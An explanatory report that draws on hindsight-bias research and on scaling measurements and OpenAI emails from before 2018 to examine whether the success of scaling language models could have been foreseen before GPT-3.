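# Hindsight Bias About AI Scaling and What Could Have Been Known Before GPT-3

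## Hindsight bias and what it means to know a result in advance

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. In 2020 the American company OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, a chat service built on a descendant of GPT-3, and investors and rival companies soon spent heavily on even larger models. The investment seems obvious in hindsight, because the method existed, bigger versions of it worked better, and only the money seemed to be missing.

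Whether the success of scaling was obvious before GPT-3 depends on what evidence and beliefs existed at particular dates, and how much money was available. Scaling means training a model with more parameters, data and computation while keeping the method largely the same. The answer bears, for instance, on whether a rational investor in 2018 should have spent more on scaling. The question is hard to answer fairly because everyone who considers it already knows the outcome. Psychologists call this difficulty hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable after learning it than one would have judged it before.

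### Training, loss and power laws

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by, called parameters, start out random. To train a language model, engineers feed the network text, and it outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. An automatic procedure works out whether a small increase or a small decrease in each parameter would have made the true next token more probable, and shifts the parameter that way. It repeats this for billions of tokens. The model acquires whatever grammar and facts it has because they help with prediction, not because anyone programs them in.

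Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token of text, so doubling both the number of parameters and the amount of text quadruples the compute.

Researchers usually evaluate a language model by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The loss for a single token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and researchers average this over many tokens. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred.

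When researchers train a series of models of different sizes and plot the losses, the points often follow a power law:

$$L = a\,C^{-b}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute, and *a* and *b* are constants that the researchers fit to their measurements. Many versions add another constant for the part of text that no model could predict. If *b* = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89, whatever the starting amount, and the points lie on a straight line on logarithmic axes. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. A fitted formula that relates loss to parameters, data or compute in this way is called a scaling law.

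Such a line can be encouraging, because it is regular enough to extend, or discouraging, because each further step takes ten times the resources of the last. The formula alone does not determine how far the line continues past the last measured point, or how much a given drop in loss would improve abilities that people would pay for. Anyone who "knew" in 2018 that scaling would be worthwhile needed a view on both questions.

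### What knowing the outcome does to judgment

The standard experiment dates from 1975, and *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the original paper. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know. One account described the war that broke out in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The students estimated the probability of four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence stating how the war had ended. Each was given a different ending, so three of the four read a false one.

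English-speaking students who heard no ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who heard that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Students who were falsely told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who heard no ending. In all 24 such comparisons, across four events, participants who heard an ending gave it a higher probability than those who heard none, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

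Being told the outcome also changed which facts looked like evidence. The account mentioned that British officers learned caution "only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students in a Hebrew-speaking group rated this fact at 4.28 when they knew no ending, 5.78 when they believed the British had won and 4.11 when they believed the Gurkhas had. Similarly, an early graph of errors falling as data grew could easily seem more significant after GPT-3 than it did in the year it came out, when it was one graph among a great many.

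This first experiment doesn't show that anyone made a mistake, since learning how a war ended may teach something real about wars of that kind. Fischhoff's next two experiments rule out that explanation. In one, eighty students heard an ending and had to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still gave it a probability 9.2 points higher than students who really did not know. In the other, 94 students had to guess what uninformed students had answered. Those who had heard an ending guessed a probability 8.7 points higher than those who had not. Knowing the ending distorted their estimates of what uninformed people expected, and anyone judging an investor of 2018 has to make that kind of estimate.

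Hindsight bias also distorts people's memories of their own predictions. Shortly before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months later, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not.

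A large training run is an experiment, so the closest laboratory parallel is research on how people judge scientific results. In *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977), Slovic and Fischhoff described study designs to readers and told some of them the findings. According to a summary by Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (2023), readers who were told the findings were less surprised by them, and thought them more likely to replicate, than readers who were given the same findings only as possibilities.

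### How well the effect has held up

Chen and colleagues (2021) closely replicated both classic designs in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*. For Fischhoff's second experiment, they found an effect of *d* = 0.60 with 890 participants, according to *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications. (*d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. At 0.60, with bell-shaped distributions, the average informed person scores higher than about 73% of the uninformed.) For the experiment on scientific findings, FORRT's entry on the 1977 paper reports *d* = 0.40 with 608 participants.

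The same atlas lists two failures to replicate the 1975 work, one by Pinto in 2024 and one by Seda and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Hindsight Bias*. Seda and colleagues ran a preregistered replication of Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between foresight and hindsight. They did find a small effect, *d* = 0.12, when they pooled all the comparisons in an exploratory analysis. Their printed confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is not centred on that figure, so there may be a misprint. Both studies added the same unusual extension, on depressive symptoms, and the descriptions of their results are nearly identical. They may well rest on the same data, in which case it would be misleading to count two failures against one success.

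Older meta-analyses found a modest average effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a *d* of roughly 0.35. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, found a *d* of 0.39 across 95 studies, with larger effects for almanac questions than for real events and case histories.

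This evidence supports a real tendency of moderate size, though some samples and materials barely show it. It doesn't justify dismissing any particular claim that "it was obvious" as bias. A distortion of ten percentage points can make a 50% chance feel like 60%, but it can't on its own turn a 5% chance into a certainty. Laboratory figures may, however, understate the effect of years of retelling. Fischhoff (1976), in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, noted that memory distortions grew as the delay between answering and recalling increased from nothing to an hour, then to weeks and months. People who now recall what they thought about language models in 2018 do so after a much longer delay.

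### Kinds of "I knew it", and outcome bias

In their review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) divide the bias into three components. Memory distortion is misremembering an earlier prediction, as when a researcher recalls having predicted that scaling would work but was lukewarm in emails at the time. Inevitability is the belief that the event had to happen, as when a historian writes that something like GPT-3 had to come once chips were cheap enough. Foreseeability is the feeling of having seen it coming. A person can misremember a forecast without thinking the event was bound to happen. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' recalled expectations shifted toward the outcome by 7.2 points, while their ratings of how foreseeable and how inevitable it was fell by 12.6 and 8.5.

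According to Roese and Vohs, hindsight bias depends partly on how neatly an outcome can be explained afterwards. A neater explanation makes the outcome seem more inevitable, and even a surprise comes to look predictable once somebody has found a coherent explanation. Scaling has a very neat explanation, with one cause (size) and one effect. Self-regard also plays a part. People who were in control of something that went badly tend to say that nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to claim that they did. If that pattern holds in AI, an investor who turned down a language-model company will underestimate how much they foresaw and an onlooker will overestimate it, so averaging their recollections won't correct the bias. Simply asking experts isn't a reliable solution either. The 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to a smaller bias, but Guilbault and colleagues, who defined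 expertise more strictly, found no relation.

Hindsight bias is often accompanied by outcome bias, which is judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in 1988 with only 20 participants, and *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692. Participants in the repeat study read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. He, or in some versions his physician, decides to go ahead. Participants who read that the operation succeeded rated the decision much better than those who read that it failed, with effects between *d* = 0.77 and 1.1. Among participants who said that outcomes should not count,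 the effect was still 0.64.

These numbers are larger than those for hindsight bias, and the error is cruder, since the judges could see the 8% figure throughout. A judge can show outcome bias without misjudging the odds, so even a correct estimate of the odds in 2018 would not stop people from calling those who paid for scaling wise and those who declined foolish.

### Why warnings hardly help

Reading about hindsight bias may not protect people from it. Fischhoff tested this in his 1976 report with general-knowledge questions. People who saw the right answer circled, and had to respond as if they hadn't, gave it an average probability of 0.62, compared with 0.53 among people who had not seen it. Two other groups who saw the answers did no better. One was urged to work as hard as possible and also gave 0.62. The other read a full explanation of the bias, with a worked example and advice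 to think about how the wrong answer might have seemed right, and gave 0.63.

Yudkowsky's *Hindsight bias* (2007) describes a 1995 legal experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski. A city had decided not to pay someone to watch a drawbridge, and participants had to find the city negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10%. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought no precaution was necessary. Of those who also knew that a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent. In a third group, who knew of the flood but were explicitly instructed to avoid hindsight bias, 56% did. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) states that warnings have no discernible effect.

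Making people imagine another result does seem to reduce the bias, at least sometimes. Slovic and Fischhoff found a smaller bias when they made readers consider how a study could have come out differently. In two experiments with 112 and 166 people, Munnich and colleagues had every participant explain an alternative finding before rating the real one. They found little hindsight bias and suspect that the explaining had removed it. Roese and Vohs consider the technique consistently effective if people stop at two or three alternatives, because they think struggling to come up with a tenth makes the real outcome look more certain again. However, in the meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues, studies that tried to reduce the bias did not, taken together, show less of it.

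People can sometimes correct for hindsight bias better than Fischhoff's students did. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who first judged an outcome under hindsight instructions gave it an average probability of 58.85%. When then asked for a foresight judgment, they lowered it to 49.22%, a correction about as large as the usual bias. Trying to correct for the bias is therefore worthwhile. It is easy to state two other ways scaling could have turned out. The curve could have flattened just past the last measured point, or loss could have kept falling without producing anything customers wanted.

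### What an outcome may legitimately teach

Knowing the result can also help. Fischhoff describes a judge who has seen four wars indistinguishable from the one in Nepal, two of them Gurkha victories. If the Gurkhas win a fifth such war, the judge should raise the estimate of their chance of winning the next one above 50% (to 60%, by simple counting). According to Roese and Vohs, such knowledge is useful for present actions and future plans but leads to error when used to evaluate people who didn't have it.

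A hypothetical calculation shows the difference between learning from a result and hindsight bias. Suppose the evidence in 2018 supported a 30% probability for an optimistic view of scaling, on which a large training run has a 90% chance of success, and a 70% probability for a pessimistic view, on which it has a 10% chance. The overall chance of success was then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 34%. If the run succeeds, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the optimistic view to 0.27/0.34, or about 79%, and the chance that the next run of the same kind succeeds to about 74%. Hindsight bias is the mistake of thinking that 74% was also the right estimate in 2018, when the evidence supported 34%.

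But the calculation assumes that everyone agrees on what the evidence of 2018 supported, and people seldom agree on this about real history. Suppose one analyst at the time put the chance of success at 80% and another put it at 10%, and a historian can't tell which of them had read the evidence properly. The success favours the 80% estimate by eight to one. A historian who started out undecided should now be 89% confident in that estimate, and their best estimate of the original chance of success should rise from 45% to 72%. This large revision isn't biased, because an outcome is evidence about how strong the earlier case was. The outcome is weak evidence, though, if the optimist was just as enthusiastic about every new technique, and it loses most of its use once the historian can check the analysts' arguments directly.

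### Three meanings of "it could have been known"

People who say the success of language models could have been known in advance may be making any of three claims, and proof of one is often presented as proof of another.

- **Public evidence pointed to it.** One published measurement can establish this. It is also the weakest of the claims, because evidence can point towards a result and leave it improbable. A graph that should have moved a reader from 5% to 15% pointed the right way.
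- **Some people believed it for good reasons.** Here one needs a statement from the time and the reasoning behind it. In a large field somebody believes almost anything, so the mere existence of a believer who turned out right shows little. The reasons have to hold up without help from the result.
- **Its probability was high enough to justify a given sum.** If an investor pays a cost *c* for a chance *p* of a payoff *v*, the investment breaks even when *p* = *c*/*v*. A 5% chance at a billion dollars justifies spending ten million and does not justify spending a hundred million. Without a sum in it, the claim is incomplete.

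The claim about money must also account for everything else that looked equally promising at the time. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had warning signs about the rubber seals that failed, but he argues that acting on them in advance would have meant acting on every warning that looked equally serious, which would have cost far more than fixing the seals. Likewise, an investor who should have backed scaling on the evidence of 2018 should also have backed whatever else looked as good then, including projects that have since come to nothing and are now forgotten. The payoff should be compared with the cost of backing all of them.

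### The test: dated records

Memory drifts toward the outcome, and warnings don't stop it. The rest of this report therefore bases claims about what somebody knew or believed in a given year on documents written by then, such as papers, emails, budgets, or numerical forecasts. A later interview can explain such a document or lead to one, but cannot replace it. Yudkowsky similarly advises forecasters to write down their predictions before the result arrives.

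Dated records are also biased, because people look for the documents that turned out right. They quote a confident 2017 memo about scaling and overlook an equally confident memo about a method that was abandoned. The sceptics' papers and the record of what the believers got wrong therefore count for as much as the believers' papers.

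## Up to 2017: what measurements of scaling showed

By the end of 2017 researchers had measured how accuracy changes with more data and larger models in text, translation, images and speech. In most of these measurements, accuracy was still improving slowly at the largest scale tested, while in some it had levelled off. The evidence was public, and most of it came from Microsoft, Google and the Chinese search company Baidu.

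### Early measurements in text, translation and images

Banko and Brill, two Microsoft researchers who wanted a better grammar checker, considered designing new algorithms but first tried giving existing ones more text. Their 2001 paper, *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, tested how well four simple programs chose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text already contains the right answers, so they could train on a billion words without labeling them by hand. That was about a thousand times more text than anyone had used for this task. Accuracy kept rising by similar amounts with each tenfold increase in text. Between a million words and a billion, the error rate fell from 3.8% to 1.2% for "then" and "than", and from 18.2% to 9.8% for "among" and "between".

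The same experiment shows that a short curve can mislead. Banko and Brill, in *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, also plotted the results only up to a million words, and remarked that such a graph might lead a reader to expect only minor gains from more text. Earlier studies of programs that parse sentences had stopped at about that size, where their curves seemed to flatten. In the full experiment, a program that did little more than count neighbouring words did better with ten million words than any of the others did with one million. But Banko and Brill also examined the errors that one program still made after training on a billion words, and judged that no amount of data would have fixed 42% of them, because the program looked only at nearby words.

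Google trained language models for translation at a much larger scale. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, used up to 2 trillion tokens of text. Their model was a table of how often short sequences of words occur, with up to 300 billion entries, and it helped a translation system prefer natural wording. Because it was not a neural network, the work gives little evidence about how neural networks scale, but it shows that a company would process trillions of words for a better language model when it had a product that used one.

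In image recognition, the largest standard training set had stayed at about a million pictures for five years while chips became more powerful and networks larger. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, used 300 million pictures that Google's software had labelled, with about a fifth of the labels wrong. They first trained a network on these pictures, then trained it further on ImageNet, the standard set of 1.2 million labelled pictures. The network named the main object correctly in 79.2% of ImageNet's test pictures, compared with 77.5% for the same network trained on ImageNet alone. On COCO, a test of locating objects within a scene, the score rose from 34.3 to 37.4.

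That is a small gain from about 250 times as many pictures, and Sun and colleagues called such gains "modest". They also had reasons to think they had underestimated the value of the data. Training took two months on 50 GPUs (the chips researchers use to train neural networks), so they stopped well short of the planned number of passes and could not search for better settings. An earlier study had found that training on 100 million pictures brought no further gains in locating objects, and Sun and colleagues suspected its networks had been too small to benefit. In their own tests, the extra data raised a 152-layer network's score on COCO by 3 points and a 50-layer network's by only 1.87.

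For the paper, Sun and colleagues also asked several researchers what they expected from far larger datasets. They generally expected performance to improve, but by less and less as the data grew. So in 2017 people commonly thought that more data helps, but doubted whether it would help enough to justify the cost.

### What size bought language models

Researchers who trained large neural language models usually reported perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. Many used a public benchmark of about 0.8 billion words of news, introduced in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013).

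In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016), Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues at Google Brain cut the best single-model perplexity on this benchmark from 51.3 to 30.0. They used LSTMs, then the standard networks for text, which read one word at a time and keep a running summary of what came before. Their best models were the largest that fitted into a GPU's memory, and one section of the paper is titled "Size Matters". Their smallest LSTM reached a perplexity of 54.1, while one with about 60 times as many parameters in its LSTM layers reached 30.6. This is a 14% fall in loss, from 3.99 to 3.42. The best result took three weeks on 32 GPUs.

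Both size and training method contributed to the improvement. One large model went from 37.9 to 32.2 at the same size when the team randomly switched off half of certain connections during training, which discourages memorising. The previous record holder had about 20 times as many parameters as the model that beat it. A reader could have found support in this paper for either building bigger networks or finding better methods.

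The final system, an average of several models, wrote fluent but factually unreliable news prose. One of its sentences begins "About 800 people gathered at Hever Castle on Long Beach", although Hever Castle is in the English countryside.

A year later, another Google Brain team tried to greatly increase a model's number of parameters while keeping the compute per word about the same. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) describes their "mixture of experts", a layer made of up to 131,072 small networks called experts. For each word, another small network picks four experts, and only those run. The largest model had 137 billion parameters, not far below GPT-3's 175 billion, although GPT-3 uses all of its parameters for every token.

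On 100 billion words of news, perplexity fell from 47.0 for an ordinary LSTM model to 28.9 for a mixture-of-experts model with 68 billion parameters. Each increase in size helped less than the one before. Increasing the parameters from 273 million to 1.1 billion lowered the loss by 0.077. The next three quadruplings lowered it by 0.057, 0.040 and 0.027, and a final doubling to 137 billion made the model slightly worse. Shazeer and colleagues suggested that the largest model used too small a share of its experts at a time. An investor who saw only this curve would have had good reason to think that language models were close to a limit.

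A smaller comparison in the same paper covered three models with about 4.3 billion parameters each that used different amounts of compute per word. Raising the compute about fourfold lowered the loss by 0.086, and raising it about fourfold again lowered it by 0.111. The gains from adding compute didn't fade, unlike the gains from adding parameters without compute. Three models are too few to establish a law, but they show that the flattening curve wasn't evidence against scaling as a whole. Shazeer and colleagues stated the goal of training a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words, and thought more hardware should make it possible.

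They also measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a system's output matches human translations. A mixture of experts with 8.7 billion parameters scored 40.56 from English to French and 26.03 from English to German. Google's existing system, with 278 million parameters, scored 39.22 and 24.91. The new model had about thirty times the parameters and scored a little over one BLEU point higher, with less than half the arithmetic per word. The gains were larger when one model handled twelve language pairs. The mixture of experts beat the earlier multilingual system on eleven of them, by up to 5.84 points, but did worse from English to Korean, probably because the team had trained it too often on the same few examples.

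### The Baidu experiment

Each of these studies covered only text or only images. In December 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu published a much more systematic measurement, *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*. They wanted to know whether a developer could predict the benefit of more data before paying for it. They covered translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and used about 50 years of GPU time.

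For each task they took a leading model and a large training set, shuffled the set, and split it into shards. The smallest shard was typically around 0.1% of the set, and each shard was about twice the size of the one before. They then searched for the model size that did best on the smallest shard, used it to guess a range of sizes for the next shard, and searched again. They scored every model on the same held-out data.

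The search for the best size matters because a model of fixed size eventually runs out of capacity. The team's speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million parameters at about 860 hours. A researcher who tested only the smaller one would conclude that more recordings were useless. When the team instead joined up the best result for each shard, the improvement continued much further and followed a power law:

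$$\varepsilon(m) = \alpha\,m^{\beta}$$

Here *ε* is the error, *m* is the amount of training data, and *α* and *β* are constants that the team fitted to the measurements. The exponent *β* is negative, and the further it is from zero, the faster the error falls. Existing theory mostly predicted −0.5 or −1. The measured exponents were nearly all much closer to zero, so extra data reduced the error of real networks more slowly than the theory implied.

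If *k* times as much data halves the error, then *k*^*β* = 1/2, so *k* = 2^(1/|*β*|). The last column of the table gives *k* for the exponents that Hestness and colleagues reported.

| Task | Measure | Exponent *β* | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Wrong first guess | −0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | Wrong tokens | −0.128 | 225 times |
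| Language modelling, by character | Loss | −0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Language modelling, by word | Loss | −0.0656 | 39,000 times |

Hestness and colleagues divided a typical curve into three regions. In the first, the model has so little data that it can only guess. In the image task, networks with fewer than about 25 pictures of each kind of object were hardly better than chance, wrong 99.9% of the time. In the second, the power-law region, each doubling of the data removes the same fraction of the error. In the third, the error must stop falling, because some labels are wrong and some questions have no certain answer. The team reached this region only in toy problems, not in a real task.

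A small pilot run before a large investment may fall in the first region, where the model has too little data to do better than guessing. Performance then stays flat, and nobody can tell from the pilot whether slightly more data would bring a steep improvement.

Perhaps the most surprising finding was that, in these tests, better methods gave a one-off gain but barely changed how quickly models improved with more data. For word-level language models, the team compared LSTMs of two and four layers with recurrent highway networks, a substantially different design. The four-layer LSTM was about 1.5% less accurate than the two-layer one, but all three designs improved at nearly the same rate as the data grew. In the character-level models, changing the procedure that adjusts the parameters lowered the whole error curve by about 5% and left its slope almost unchanged. Two very different speech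 models had exponents of −0.299 and −0.296.

That finding supports spending on scale, because Hestness and colleagues considered advances in architecture unreliable and growth in data and compute much easier to plan. They suggested that companies use the curves to decide how much data to collect and which hardware to build. But the team tried only a few designs for each task, so some untested design might have had a steeper curve. A one-off gain can also matter a great deal when the curve is shallow. With an exponent of −0.0656, a method that lowers the loss by 5% helps about as much as doubling the data.

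### Speech looked better than language

An investor at the end of 2017 might have read the table as a ranking of where more data would help most. Ten times the data would halve a speech recogniser's errors, which a customer would notice immediately, but would lower a word-level language model's loss by only 14%. The largest training subset in the language model experiment held about 330 million words, so halving the loss would take about 13 trillion, more than six times what Brants and colleagues had processed for Google.

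The compute would grow even faster than the data. Hestness and colleagues found that the best size for a two-layer LSTM grew roughly as the data to the power 0.69, so 39,000 times the data would need a model about 1,500 times larger. Since compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, training would take about 57 million times the original compute. Hestness and colleagues concluded that current language models would need significantly more data to improve significantly. They thought the potential gains from making the curve steeper were immense, but reported that they had not found a way to do it.

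But the ranking compares things that are not comparable. An error rate in speech recognition can in principle come close to zero, because a clear recording nearly determines its transcript. Even a perfect language model, though, can't reliably predict whether a writer will follow "She ordered a cup of" with "tea", "coffee" or "soup". Its loss would therefore be well above zero, and halving a real model's loss may be impossible with any amount of data.

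Such a floor also makes progress look slower than it is. Suppose a model has a loss of 4.0 and no model can get below 2.5, so only 1.5 can be removed. If 32 times the data halves that part, an exponent of −0.2, the total falls to 3.25. A researcher who fits a plain power law to the two totals gets an exponent of −0.06, close to Baidu's figure for words, and calculates that halving the loss would take about 100,000 times the data. In fact the removable part is shrinking quickly, and no amount of data could halve the total loss, because 2.0 is below the floor. These numbers exaggerate the effect, since a floor that high would probably have bent the line visibly over Baidu's 400-fold range of data. Hestness and colleagues saw no such bend, but their measurements could not locate the real floor.

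The units differ as well. Loss is a logarithm, so a modest fall can stand for a large change in the model's predictions. If a model starts at a loss of 4.0 and ten times the data lowers it by 14%, its perplexity drops from 55 to 31. Jozefowicz and colleagues had reported an improvement of about that size as a major advance. Even within the image task, the exponent depended on the measure. It was −0.309 for pictures where the network's first guess was wrong, and −0.488 for pictures where all five of its best guesses were wrong. The same networks needed nine times the data to halve the first kind of error and about four times to halve the second. Hestness and colleagues warned that the exponents for loss and for classification error could not be directly compared.

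The cost of data also varies widely between fields. Baidu's speech models were trained on 11,940 hours of transcribed speech, and ten times as much would mean finding or paying for more than 100,000 further hours. A language model needs only text, because the next word serves as the label, and Banko and Brill wrote in 2001 that hundreds of billions of words were available online. A task where performance improves slowly with more data may therefore be a better investment than one where it improves quickly, if data for the first is cheap and plentiful and labelled examples for the second soon run out.

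A careful reader in 2017 could have worked out all of these corrections. They remove the apparent reason to prefer speech, but on their own they don't justify preferring language, because they don't show how much a lower loss would be worth.

### How far the evidence reached

By the end of 2017 a company could predict fairly well what loss a somewhat larger language model would reach. Predictions far beyond the measured range were much less secure. Baidu's word-level models covered a 400-fold range of data, and GPT-3 would later train on about a thousand times more text than the largest of them. Even within the 400-fold range, the models' loss began to drift above the trend line at about 10% of the billion-word dataset, and Hestness and colleagues had to adjust the training settings to bring it back to the line or close to it. They attributed the drift to those settings and turned out to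 be largely right, but a sceptic could reasonably have taken it as the beginning of a plateau.

None of these language models was a Transformer, the architecture that Google researchers introduced in June 2017 and OpenAI later used for GPT-3. Baidu's results suggested that a new architecture would lower the curve without making it steeper, but nobody had yet published a comparable test of Transformers. In 2019, members of the Baidu group estimated the resources needed to keep following their own curves. OpenAI published a comparable test of Transformers in 2020.

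The experiments also measured each model only on the kind of task it was trained for. GPT-3 attracted attention because it could translate or answer questions after reading a few examples in its input, an ability that researchers call few-shot learning. As of 2017, nobody had plotted how this ability changed with scale, so there was no trend to extrapolate. The 2013 benchmark paper by Chelba and colleagues listed speech recognition, translation, spelling correction and on-screen keyboards as uses for language models. In each of these, the language model was a component that slightly improved another product.

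A lower loss didn't reliably mean a better product. Jozefowicz and colleagues wrote that better language models "often (although not always)" improved the systems that used them. Shazeer and colleagues' translation results include a clear exception. Google had trained one version of its English-to-French system further, directly on a measure of translation quality. Its perplexity worsened from 2.79 to 2.96, but its BLEU score rose from 39.22 to 39.92, about half the gain that the mixture of experts achieved with thirty times the parameters.

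## 2017 and 2018: who expected scale to work, and why Microsoft declined to pay for it

By 2017 several people at OpenAI believed that far more computing power would produce far more capable AI, and they asked Microsoft to supply some of it at a loss. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, with Elon Musk as a co-founder and major donor, and Musk left its board in February 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for abandoning the nonprofit's mission, and Microsoft later became a defendant too. Many emails from people at OpenAI are now public because of the lawsuit. They carry their original dates, but the record is incomplete because both sides have released emails that help their case.

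### Sutskever's argument for large networks

Ilya Sutskever, who left Google to help found OpenAI, made the best-known early statements in favour of large neural networks. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning* (September 2014), he and two Google colleagues described a system for translating English into French. It combined five LSTMs of 384 million parameters each and scored 34.81 BLEU, compared with 33.30 for an older system based on tables of phrases. They had barely tuned it and saw much room for improvement. In a guest blog post quoted in ArnoldIT's *Deep Learning in 4000 Words* (2015), Sutskever explained that neural networks had disappointed people in earlier decades because computers were slow, so the networks were tiny, and "tiny neural networks cannot achieve very high performance on anything".

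Sutskever's reasoning started from the speed of the brain. A neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, and a person can recognise an object in about a tenth of a second, so the brain can't be using more than about ten steps in sequence. A ten-layer network also takes ten. If it is big enough, it should be able to do anything a person can do in that time, and training on enough examples should find the right parameters. Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018) give these numbers in *Success is the only possible outcome*, a set of course slides adapted from Sutskever's. They conclude that with a large enough network, labelled training set and GPU budget, "success is guaranteed".

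Nobody had proved the last step, that training would find the right parameters. According to Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions*, Sutskever and Google's Jeff Dean both admitted in talks that the excitement rested on experiments, not theory. But Sutskever had a reason not to be discouraged by failed experiments. In a 2015 podcast, transcribed in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, he recalled that researchers in the early 2000s thought it impossible to train a network with ten hidden layers, and that their experiments seemed to confirm it. Those experiments failed because the researchers had set the random starting parameters at the wrong scale.

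This is a serious argument, but it covers only what people can do in a tenth of a second, such as recognising a face, which excludes writing an essay. Sutskever's confidence was also about supervised learning, in which people label each training example with the right answer. He was much less sure about unsupervised learning, in which he included learning from raw text, as GPT-3 later would. "Unsupervised learning is mysterious," he told Beyer in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries* (2015), adding that it had not yet made a profound difference to any important application. Success, for him, would mean that a system first learned from unlabelled material, such as a great many YouTube videos, and then did a task like recognising objects more accurately than labelled examples alone would allow. He thought the explanation was "right under our noses" and expected an explosion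 of new applications once somebody found it. So he foresaw great value in unlabelled data, but he expected it to come from a new understanding rather than from larger models.

The Interconnects commentary, written ten years later, shows how easily a reader can miss this difference. Its writer was "taken aback by how correct he was so long ago" and described one of Sutskever's remarks as "feeling the AGI back in 2015". (OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.) The remark was about why a simple training procedure works on neural networks at all, not about AGI or language models.

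As late as February 2016, Sutskever ranked computing power below ideas. In an email to Musk published by OpenAI (2024), he wrote that AI researchers lacked key ideas, and that computers might also be too slow, "but we can't tell". He thought large clusters of computers were worth having but wrote that they "play a less important role". He also thought the field was "doing pretty badly with language right now".

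### The emails of 2017 and 2018

Sutskever's view of compute had changed by the middle of 2017. On June 12 he told Musk that 95% of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly. He explained that until recently a large cluster could run many experiments side by side but couldn't speed up a single one, so a university laboratory could compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips on one experiment, so they could run an experiment a hundred times bigger in about the same time.

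His main example was Dota 2, an online strategy game for two teams of five. OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to train a program to play a simplified version, one player against one. The program played against copies of itself, and training strengthened the choices that led to wins. Sutskever called self-play "a key path to AGI", because an opponent that keeps improving always provides a challenge of the right difficulty. He thought even the one-against-one game would need more compute, and that the full game would need experiments at least ten times larger.

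A month later, in an email of July 12, 2017 titled *The business of building AGI*, he asked for OpenAI's cluster to grow from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million for the hardware and $5–6 million to run for a year. He wrote that spending would have to rise exponentially after that, but that he had "reason to believe AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

He wrote that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. His explanation was that researchers lose track of experiments that run longer, and choose a bigger model when training takes less time. He concluded that the hardware of the day limits which breakthroughs are possible. He also listed several ideas that were still missing, such as how a system could use what it learned about one thing to learn another, and trusted that researchers would find them once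 they had fast enough computers.

This is strong evidence that somebody in 2017 believed in scale and was thinking in billions of dollars. But Sutskever expected the decisive algorithm to come from experiments in "a competitive multiagent simulation", meaning more work like the Dota project. He mentioned chatbots only once, in a list of things to expect within three years. OpenAI wrote in a 2024 timeline that research progress in early 2017 showed it would need billions for compute. The emails support that claim, although the progress they describe was mostly in games and robotics.

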